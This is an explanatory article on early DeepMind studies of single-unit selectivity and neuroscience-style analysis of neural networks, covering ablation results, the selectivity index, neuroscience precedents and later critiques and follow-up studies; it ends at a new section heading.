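# Early DeepMind studies of single-unit selectivity and neuroscience-style network analysis

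## What is a selective unit, and why did researchers study single units?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, studied trained neural networks much as neuroscientists and psychologists study brains and behaviour. They recorded the responses of single artificial neurons, deleted neurons to see how much performance fell, compared whole populations of neurons, and gave networks behavioural tests. In the best-known of these studies, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class of image matter no more to a network's performance than neurons with no clear preference. This result called into question the focus of much earlier research, in both neuroscience and machine learning, on neurons whose responses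 are easy to describe.

### A small image classifier

An artificial neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in these steps, which are called weights. For example, a small network might sort colour photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Its first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. Within a layer, each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The neuron's output for a given photograph is called its activation. The last layer has three neurons, one per class, and the network's answer is the class whose neuron has the largest output.

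Most image networks of the period were convolutional, meaning that a layer reuses one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. A filter for vertical edges produces a high number wherever the picture has a vertical edge, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. Because every number in the map comes from the same filter, Morcos and colleagues count the whole map as one unit, while in an ordinary layer a unit is a single neuron. When they measure a map's selectivity, they average its values over all positions to get a single activation.

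Suppose the layer just before the output has 20 units. Each photograph then produces a list of 20 activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with 20 axes. Unit 7's activation is the point's position along one axis. The quantity "0.6 times unit 7 minus 0.8 times unit 12" is its position along a slanted line through the same space. In this research, a direction is either one unit's activation or a weighted combination of several, treated as a single quantity.

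To measure selectivity, researchers can average each unit's activation over many photographs of each class. Unit 7 might average 4.0 for cats, 0.2 for dogs and 0.1 for trucks, which would make it a selective unit. Unit 12 might average 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, with high activations for some photographs that have nothing obvious in common, so it would not count as selective. Class selectivity is how much more a unit responds to the class that activates it most than to the others, and Morcos and colleagues score it on an index from 0 to 1.

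Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a set of example photographs correctly. Its training accuracy is the share of those photographs it labels correctly, and its test accuracy is the share it labels correctly in a separate set not used in training. Good performance on the test set is called generalisation. A large enough network can memorise the label of each training photograph without learning any pattern that applies to new ones, and so score 100% on the training set while doing no better than chance on the test set.

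An experimenter can test whether the network needs unit 7 by ablating it, which means fixing its activation at zero for every photograph, and then measuring accuracy again. The unit's importance is the drop in accuracy, which depends on the classes included. For example, ablation might lower accuracy on cats from 90% to 84% and leave accuracy on dogs and trucks at 90%. The unit's importance is then six percentage points for cats and, if the test set has equal numbers of each class, two points over all three classes.

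The question whether selective units are important ones then becomes a question about a correlation across many units. Researchers in this area usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the numbers and compares only their order. Rank all n units by selectivity, rank them again by importance, and let d be the difference between a unit's two ranks. If there are no ties,

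ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five units rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for selectivity and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 for importance, the squared differences between the ranks add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8, a strong agreement. If the importance ranks were 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, the sum would be 20 and ρ would be zero, so knowing that one unit is more selective than another would not help predict which is more important to the network. A ρ of −1 means the two orders are exactly reversed.

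### One cell at a time

The interest in single units came from neuroscience, where for a long time recording techniques let researchers study little else. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, give this limitation as part of the reason neuroscientists concentrated on single neurons with clearly defined tuning, meaning a clear preference for some kind of stimulus.

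The model for such work was David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's study of the cat's visual cortex. Their mentor, Stephen Kuffler, had found that cells carrying signals out of the retina respond to small spots of light. Hubel and Wiesel tried spots of light while recording from the cortex, but the cells did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the breakthrough came in 1958, after several hours of recording from one cell. They slid a black dot into the instrument that projected light into the cat's eye, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". In 1959 they reported that a slit of light at a particular angle excited cells in this part of the brain.

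Wurtz (2009), in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, explains why the result drew such wide interest. Psychologists had studied visual perception for a century but had almost no idea what neurons contributed to it. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells whose preferences could be described in a few words and explained by the previous stage of processing. A cortical cell would respond to a slit if it received signals from a row of spot-detecting cells. In 1962 they distinguished these "simple" cells from "complex" ones, which tolerate more variation in the slit's position, and argued that a complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells tuned to the same angle. Perception began to look like a series of stages, each made up of cells whose preferences could be described.

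Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) turned the single-neuron approach into a doctrine. One of its proposals was that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Taken to its limit, this idea leads to one cell for each familiar thing. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Jerome Lettvin and Jerzy Konorski arrived at versions of the one-cell idea almost simultaneously in the 1960s, and Lettvin's gave it a lasting nickname, the "grandmother cell".

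*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported neurons that seemed very much like grandmother cells. The team worked with eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the brain to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient looked at about 90 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the team showed three to eight different views of each subject whose picture had made a neuron fire. One neuron in the hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to essentially nothing else among 87 images. Another, in a different patient, fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in a Catwoman costume, and the written words "Halle Berry", which have no visual feature in common.

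Later researchers called such neurons concept cells, though some reserve the term for neurons that respond to both the picture and the written name. They accounted for a small minority of the 993 signals that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded, some from single neurons and some from small clusters. Only 132 responded to any picture, 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same subject, and 8 responded to both pictures of a person and that person's name.

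The team also denied that they had found one neuron per concept, for three reasons. First, some neurons responded to two different people. The Aniston neuron, for example, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Second, a half-hour session can test only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Third, if each neuron responded to only one thing, the team would have been very unlikely to find that thing with fewer than a hundred pictures, so their repeated success suggests that each cell responds to more things than the experiment revealed.

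### Neurons with no clear preference

While concept cells were becoming famous, other neuroscientists were studying neurons that could not be described briefly. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) described neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, as having mixed selectivity, meaning that they were tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task at once.

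A population of such neurons can be perfectly informative even when each neuron is ambiguous. Suppose an animal chooses left or right after either a flash or a sound. Neuron A has a baseline rate of 10 spikes a second. Its rate rises by 3 for a left choice and falls by 3 for a right one, and it also rises by 3 for a flash and falls by 3 for a sound. Neuron B responds the same way to the choice but the opposite way to the flash and sound. When A fires at 10, the animal could have chosen left after a sound or right after a flash. Adding the two neurons' rates cancels the effect of the flash and sound, leaving 26 for every left choice and 14 for every right one. The choice is therefore encoded along a direction that combines both neurons, and neither neuron responds to the choice alone.

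In this example, the two influences add. Rigotti and colleagues drew attention to nonlinear mixing, where a neuron might fire only for the combination of left and flash. That lets a later cell compute things that no weighted sum of A and B could give it, such as whether exactly one of "left" and "flash" is true. Researchers still disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compared the prefrontal and parietal cortex and found only a limited amount in both, with more in the prefrontal. This dispute doesn't affect the more basic observation that many neurons respond to several variables together.

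Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, tested directly whether neurons fall into types. They taught rats to go to one door after a rapid series of flashes or sounds and to another after a slow series, and recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in many behaviours. If neurons there were specialised, they would form clusters, with some responding to light, for example, and others to choice. The team recorded more than 300 neurons and found no clusters. Task variables were distributed randomly across the cells, and "no two were alike", as Anne Churchland put it in Neuroscience News' *Findings Challenge Assumptions About How Information Is Encoded in the Brain*. Churchland did not extend this finding to the whole brain, and named the visual cortex as a place where neurons are specialised.

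In 2018, Barrett and colleagues wrote that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and that ambiguous ones often carry substantial information about the task, especially when analysed as a population.

### Cat neurons and their relatives

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile taken up the older tradition, sometimes explicitly. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, cite both grandmother neurons and the 2005 recordings as inspiration. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contain faces. Their network had a billion connections, enormous for the time, and learned to reconstruct 10 million frames from YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, classifying an image as a face whenever the neuron's activation passed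 a threshold. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" to everything would have scored 64.8%, and when they retrained the network on frames without detectable faces, the best neuron scored 72.5%. The same network was also sensitive to human bodies and cat faces, and "cat neuron" became a common name for a unit of this kind.

To check what their face neuron responded to, Le and colleagues also used activation maximisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a given unit. The method starts from an arbitrary image x and computes how the unit's activation f(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without a limit the pixel values would keep growing, so Le and colleagues fixed their overall magnitude and searched for the x that maximises f(x)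 subject to ‖x‖ = 1. The result looked like a face. Because the search can stop at an image that is better only than those similar to it, they also looked at the real test images that activated the neuron most strongly.

Applied layer by layer, the method produces a sequence of images reminiscent of Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a set that shows edges for early units, complex textures for middle units and recognisable objects for the final units. They also note that many of the textures have no meaningful description.

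Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional network on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the regions that caused the activation, and asked online workers to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units got a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Many of the themes in the later layers were objects, more than in a network of the same architecture trained on object labels. However, the procedure covers only a unit's strongest responses, and a unit whose top 60 images share a theme may still respond moderately to many other things.

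In 2017 Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative in tone. That year, in *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues measured how selective units are for concepts in a range of networks and found that selectivity rises with depth. They also found that networks with more concept-selective units did better on a separate image task. Morcos and colleagues doubt that this shows selective units are useful, because the networks differed in size and depth, and a bigger network may have more selective units simply because it has more units.

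A unit that people can describe is not necessarily one the network depends on, though much of this work assumed it was. In the small classifier, unit 7 might be an excellent cat detector and still be dispensable, because the output layer gives its activation almost no weight or because two other units carry the same information. Unit 12, which nobody can describe, might supply half of a combination that separates dogs from trucks. Zhou and colleagues addressed a related question by stripping scene photographs down to the least that the network could still recognise. They found that 87% of the reduced bedrooms kept the bed, which shows that the network depended on beds in the picture, but not whether it depended on any particular bed unit. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, wrote that the importance of the few highly selective neurons relative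 to the puzzling majority had "remained unknown". None of the earlier studies that Morcos and colleagues reviewed had tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much the network depends on it.

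## What did DeepMind take from neuroscience?

Testing whether a network depends on its selective units requires two standard neuroscience procedures, recording from a cell and disabling it. In July 2017, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues proposed that AI researchers adopt such procedures, an idea they called "virtual brain analytics" (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*). All four also held posts in university departments of neuroscience or psychology.

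The proposal takes up three paragraphs of a long article that is mostly about the brain as a source of designs for AI. The article's main argument is that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms, and that finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to keep working on it. One example is experience replay. DeepMind's Atari-playing system stored some of its past experience and learned from it again later, an idea its designers took from theories about how the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a post on the company's website two weeks later, repeated the case for borrowing designs but left out virtual brain analytics.

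The three paragraphs start from the complaint that AI systems are "black boxes" whose internal computations even their builders understand poorly. Hassabis and colleagues suggested artificial versions of single-cell recording, brain imaging and lesion studies, which damage one part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Researchers had already begun some of this work by mapping networks' internal states and searching for the images that most strongly activate a unit. The article argued for going further because AI researchers know every component of their system and can change any of them, which experimental neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

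Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, had made a similar argument from the perspective of neuroscience. They wanted neuroscientists to study artificial networks whose wiring, activity and entire training experience they knew. They hoped to learn what it would mean to understand a complex circuit and which measurements that would require, though they did not expect the answers to carry over directly to brains.

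### Four tools

The fullest account of the toolkit is the 2018 review by David Barrett, Ari Morcos and Jakob Macke. Barrett and Morcos, the joint first authors, did the work at DeepMind, and Macke was a computational neuroscientist in Munich.

The oldest tool is the receptive field, which usually means the region of possible stimuli that makes a single neuron fire and, more loosely, the neuron's preferred stimulus. Barrett and colleagues point out that the sequence from edges to objects in image networks resembles the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. A physiologist has to guess which pictures to show and has limited time with each cell, whereas a researcher studying an artificial network can present millions of images or use the weights to construct a unit's preferred image by activation maximisation.

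Ablation measures how much the whole system relies on a neuron. Silencing one chosen cell in a living brain is very hard, although the review predicted that optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, would change this. In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate every unit in turn, restore each one exactly and record the effect on all the others.

Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity does not predict a unit's importance. Engineers had been working for decades on what does, because they delete, or "prune", parts of networks so that the networks will run on small devices. According to Barrett and colleagues, one of the best predictors of a feature map's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, Σ|w|. This sum describes how strongly the unit responds to its inputs, but not what it responds to.

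When information is spread over many neurons, researchers turn to dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few directions that capture most of a population's activity. The simplest version is principal component analysis. Let **a** be the list of activations that one photograph produces in a layer of 20 units. The method finds the list of 20 weights **w** that maximises

Var(**w** · **a**) subject to ‖**w**‖ = 1,

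where the variance is taken over all the photographs. It then looks for the next-best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If two directions account for 95% of the total variance, a flat plot shows nearly everything the 20 units do.

A low-dimensional pattern of neural activity could be a by-product of the stimuli the experimenter chose. The review describes a 2014 experiment in which Sadtler and colleagues tested this in animals. They connected recorded neurons to a brain-machine interface, whose decoder turns neural activity into an output, and then changed the decoder. The animals adapted when the new decoder required activity within the existing pattern, but failed when it required activity outside it. The pattern therefore limited what the animals could learn, at least during the experiment.

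The review reports that researchers could predict most of an artificial network's weights from about 5% of them. This is evidence that the weights are redundant, which is different from the network's activity being low-dimensional. The review also reports that relatively little is known about how the dimensionality of a network's activity relates to its performance.

The last group of tools compares whole populations, between layers, between networks, or between a network and a brain. These methods don't require pairing up individual units, which is usually impossible. Representational similarity analysis uses a table for each network showing how similar its responses are for every pair of pictures. If both tables show similar responses to cats and dogs but different responses to trucks, the two networks organise the pictures alike, even if one has 20 units and the other 2,000. Canonical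 correlation analysis looks for matching directions in the two populations. Linear regression predicts the response of each recorded brain cell from a weighted sum of network units. Using this method, Yamins and colleagues found that the middle layers of an image network best predicted cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, and the top layers best predicted cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a later one.

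A good prediction of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) note in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* that the best image classifiers explained about 60% of the variance in inferior temporal responses, but much worse classifiers explained only 5% less. The gap between trained networks and networks with random weights was also small in brain-imaging data, around 5 to 10% in most visual areas.

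Barrett and colleagues cautioned that methods might not always transfer between the two fields. Some network methods need information that neuroscientists don't have, such as the full table of weights or every stimulus the system has ever received. Artificial networks also learn by backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. Brains may not learn this way, and artificial units, unlike neurons, do not send spikes. Barrett and colleagues also worried that researchers still did not understand trained networks, even with complete access to them.

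### The microprocessor test

Some months before the DeepMind proposal, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had tried neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording analysed the chip as if it were an animal's brain, treating Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three of the animal's behaviours.

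For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still reached its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 186 were necessary for exactly one game. Each of these is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, that only one game happens to need while starting up. None is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

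Jonas and Kording then counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and looked for tuning. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, with curves like those in papers on visual cortex. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting that brightness. Dimensionality reduction did somewhat better. Of the six components it extracted, some matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. An analysis of which regions influence which found some real connections but missed others, including an obvious one from the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, to the registers.

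Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure in the data but not the hierarchy that engineering students learn, from transistors to logic gates to adders to the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. They already had complete data, so collecting more would not have helped.

These findings may apply only partly to neural networks, because a chip is far more brittle. Removing a single transistor broke every game in 44% of cases, whereas Barrett and colleagues report that most single units in an image classifier have little effect on accuracy. Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from processors, and they studied the games only as they started up, with nobody playing. They also thought lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter could control which computation the chip was performing. That is easier with a classifier, where the experimenter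 can choose the inputs and measure the loss of accuracy on images of cats alone, for example.

The microprocessor study's point about interpretation does apply to neural networks. Ablation shows that a system depends on a part, but it doesn't show what the part does. Hassabis and colleagues cited the study in their own proposal as a reason to design experiments around specific hypotheses.

Another difficulty is that both articles use the phrase "ground truth", which fits the chip better than a trained network. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, so they could check each method's results against the right answer. Researchers know every weight and activation in a trained network, but they have no agreed description of its computation to use for the same check. This limits the proposal in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) to use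 networks to test neuroscience methods. Researchers can still use networks to test whether a method predicts the effect of an intervention, which is much more than most brain data allow. Neuroscientists are still interested in the idea, and a recent essay in The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* series proposes treating AI models as "model organisms" to perturb.

### Should researchers study learning instead?

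DeepMind researcher Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, a co-author of the microprocessor study, raised a more basic objection. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they doubted that a trained network can be described briefly. They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

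The argument depends on compressibility, meaning whether a skill can be reduced to a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no such rules. It has about 10^1600 reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, and centuries of instruction books have not reduced good play to a list. A network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity. Recognising objects is similar, because much knowledge about the world is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them, and a network could not work this out from any general principle.

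The evidence from compression partly supports them. Engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), and people could not interpret even those versions. The redundancy that Barrett and colleagues describe doesn't change this much, because 5% of the 60 million weights in AlexNet, a well-known image network, is still three million.

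Lillicrap and Kording thought that methods such as removing units had failed to give a good understanding of any major network, or enough insight to improve one. They advised neuroscientists to study the anatomy, the learning rules and the goals that learning serves, which can be described compactly. They also rejected a popular analogy with physics, in which temperature and pressure summarise a gas without tracking its atoms, because atoms are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life.

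Their conclusion was more tentative than their argument. They conceded that someone might eventually understand an ImageNet network, and that this must be far easier than understanding a brain. They also raised the possibility that a future AI could understand such networks even if people cannot.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against the hope of a complete account that is short enough to communicate and good enough to do the task. Much of the DeepMind work had a narrower aim. For example, researchers can determine whether selective units matter more than unselective ones even if no one can summarise the network. The tools were also somewhat more useful to engineers than Lillicrap and Kording suggested. The Barrett review mentions that comparing layers during training had led researchers to a training method that needs less computation, in which they stop adjusting the early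 layers once those have settled.

Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, later joined Saxe and colleagues in a reply to the learning-first view. They objected that this view gave neuroscientists "only the scantiest roadmap". If their job is to choose an architecture, a learning rule and a goal and see what emerges, it is hard to say which hypotheses about the brain they are testing, or how their work differs from ordinary AI research.

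They preferred to simplify networks until mathematics can describe them. In a deep linear network, each unit outputs its weighted sum without setting negative values to zero. With two layers of weights, the output is

**y** = W₂W₁**x**.

The network can only compute what a single layer could, because W₂W₁ is itself a table of weights. Learning is more complicated, because the best change to W₁ depends on the current W₂ and vice versa. For some starting conditions, theorists have solved exactly how every weight changes over time. In these solutions, the network learns the strongest regularities in its data first, so it separates animals from plants before it separates roses from daisies, with fairly sudden transitions between stages. Children learn categories in a similar order. The solutions explain how a network learns, which is where Lillicrap and Kording had said to look, but they come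 from networks much simpler than the ones people use.

Research on large language models has not settled the dispute. Like the 2017 proposal, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, copy and manipulate these systems in ways that are impossible with a brain. But it describes the study of their internal mechanisms as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

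### The people and the institution

Several of the researchers had come straight from laboratories that study animals or people. Morcos studied how neurons integrate information during decisions for his doctorate in neurobiology at Harvard, which he finished in 2016, and joined DeepMind the same year, according to AI Engineer's *Ari Morcos*, a conference biography. He left in 2018 for Facebook AI Research and later co-founded DatologyAI, which selects and improves training data. Matthew Botvinick, the senior author of the 2018 ablation study, is a psychiatrist by training and joined DeepMind in 2016 after 20 years in academia. He now leads Anthropic's work on AI and the rule of law, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*. Summerfield, an Oxford professor, became a research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute in January 2024, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is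 appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). His responsibility there is the societal effects of AI, according to Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024).

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team to form Google DeepMind, and Hassabis explained the merger to staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. The following year Kim Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist at the company, discussed what had happened to its neuroscience group in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. The group had chosen problems that mattered to both fields, such as how to keep learning without forgetting, and Botvinick used to describe its members as bilingual. By 2024 they had "largely been pivoting". Stachenfeld said this was because making models bigger had become such a reliable way to improve them that there was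 less reason to look for ideas in other sciences. She did not accept that the original mission had failed, and pointed out that the group had produced good machine learning with little direct connection to the brain, including networks that simulate physical systems.

Her account is mainly about neuroscience as a source of designs, which had received most of the attention given to the 2017 article. It doesn't show that DeepMind stopped analysing its networks. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the company to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

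## Are selective units more important than unselective ones?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than unselective ones in three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 128 units each and sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into ten classes. The next was an 11-layer convolutional network with 2,816 feature maps, which sorted the tiny colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The largest was a 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network in which signals can also skip layers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

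For each unit, the team computed a selectivity score from the test images. They then ablated (deleted) the unit and measured its importance as the resulting rise in test loss over all classes together. Loss is the error score that training reduces, and it is more sensitive than accuracy. In most classifiers, the loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If deleting a unit lowers the probability of "cat" for a cat photograph from 0.9 to 0.6, and the network still classifies the photograph correctly, accuracy stays the same but the loss for that photograph rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

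### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their score from indices that neuroscientists use for single cells. If μ_max is a unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_−max is its average over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

The units in these layers never output negative numbers, so the index lies between 0 and 1. A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

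In a test set with ten equally common classes, a unit might output either 9 or 0, depending only on the class. If it outputs 9 only for cats, μ_max is 9, μ_−max is 0 and the index is 1. If it outputs 9 for both cats and dogs, the nine classes other than cats average 1, and the index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If it outputs 9 for five classes, the nine others average 4, and the index falls to 5/13, or about 0.38.

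One can also score a unit by its mutual information with the class, meaning how much its activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write this as

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y),

where T is the unit's output, Y is the class and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the example, the class completely determines the output, so H(T|Y) is zero and the information equals the entropy of the output. For a unit that fires for a share p of the images, that is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

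| Classes the unit fires for, out of ten | Selectivity index | Information about the class, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The cat unit has the highest possible index but carries less than half as much information as the five-class unit, because for nine out of ten images its output only rules out cats. The unit in the last row fires for every class except one. If that class is cats, the unit separates cats from everything else exactly as well as the cat unit does, yet its index is close to zero.

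Units with a low selectivity index could still be useful to a network. For example, four units that each fire for a different set of five classes can give all ten classes their own pattern of activity, while the network would need nine units if each responded to a single class. Morcos and colleagues recognised that their index is an imperfect measure of information, and repeated their experiments using mutual information instead.

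The index has other weaknesses because it compares averages. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed these with artificial data in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1, although it misses every other image of that class. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more strongly to every image of one class, can score only 0.06. Real units show similar discrepancies. In AlexNet, the hidden unit with the highest index scored 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from its preferred class.

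The meaning of a score also depends on the number of classes. For a unit that fires equally for k classes out of C, the formula reduces to (C − k)/(C + k − 2). A unit that scores 0.8 could therefore be firing for two classes out of ten, or for about 112 out of 1,000. This helps explain why Gale and colleagues found scores above 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined in one late layer of AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes. Units within one network can still be compared, but a high score on ImageNet is much less impressive than the same score on CIFAR-10.

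### What happened when the team deleted units

In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, so each ranking accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). Many highly selective units had almost no effect when Morcos and colleagues deleted them.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between a feature map's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

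The team then calculated the correlation separately for each layer. Early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, and later layers showed no relationship between selectivity and importance.

This breakdown matters because depth affects both selectivity and importance. Selectivity rose with depth in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and in all three networks deletions did more damage in early layers than in later ones. Combining layers can produce a negative correlation even if selective units matter more within every layer. Suppose three units in an early layer rank 1, 2 and 3 for selectivity, counting from the lowest, and 4, 5 and 6 for importance. Three units in a late layer rank 4, 5 and 6 for selectivity and 1, 2 and 3 for importance. Importance rises with selectivity within each layer, but ρ over all six units is −0.54.

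Amjad and colleagues argue that the negative result is an instance of this effect, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. When they analysed each layer of their own networks separately, they found a positive relationship. However, their networks were not convolutional, and they deleted units in groups. The relationship was also weak in networks trained with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training and that Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. Depth may have exaggerated the figure of −0.428, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since the layer-by-layer analysis still found a negative relationship in the early layers.

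Mutual information did not predict a unit's importance much better than the selectivity index did. Morcos and colleagues describe the results as "a little less consistent". They found that mutual information had some relationship to importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network but was a poor predictor overall. This makes it less likely that the main result is due to the index's failure to detect units that carry information about several classes.

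Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute values of a feature map's weights, which is used in pruning to predict the feature map's importance. They reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, the two measures should be correlated. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because two quantities can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and still be uncorrelated with each other.

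In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues at Osaka University later ran a similar experiment on two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in two late layers and measured selectivity with almost the same index. In the earlier layer, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the next layer, it was only about −0.1 for both networks. A different measure of selectivity, based on how few images activate a unit, gave similar results.

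These results support the 2018 study's finding that selective units are not especially important, but differ on where in a network the negative relationship appears. Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in later layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain the discrepancy. Their choice of images may also have contributed, because they used only the five images in each class that the networks recognised best.

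### Why a selective unit might seem unimportant

The way researchers measured importance favours units that respond to many classes. They deleted a unit by setting its activation to zero, which changes nothing for images on which it was already zero. Deleting a unit that responds only to cats can affect only the cat images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, while deleting one that responds to five classes can affect half. A cat unit could therefore be very useful for recognising cats and still have a low importance score over all ten classes. Kanda and colleagues explain their results in much the same way.

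Another possible reason is that units can duplicate each other. If two units carry the same information about cats, deleting either one alone may hardly raise the loss, even if the network depends heavily on having at least one of them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give this as a reason why deleting single units can lead researchers to underestimate the importance of a property that the network needs.

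Neither problem makes the 2018 measurements wrong. They measure how much overall performance a network loses when one unit is removed and all the others stay in place. Knowing a unit's class selectivity helps little in predicting that loss.

Studies of language models have since found that a unit's responses can be a better guide to its importance when researchers delete a group of units and test the ability in question. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units that responded most to a given grammatical phenomenon in each of seven models. Deleting those units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for the same number of random units. But *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which covers 17 language models, reports that a unit can respond strongly to a language without contributing much to performance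 in it.

### From "unimportant" to "harmful"

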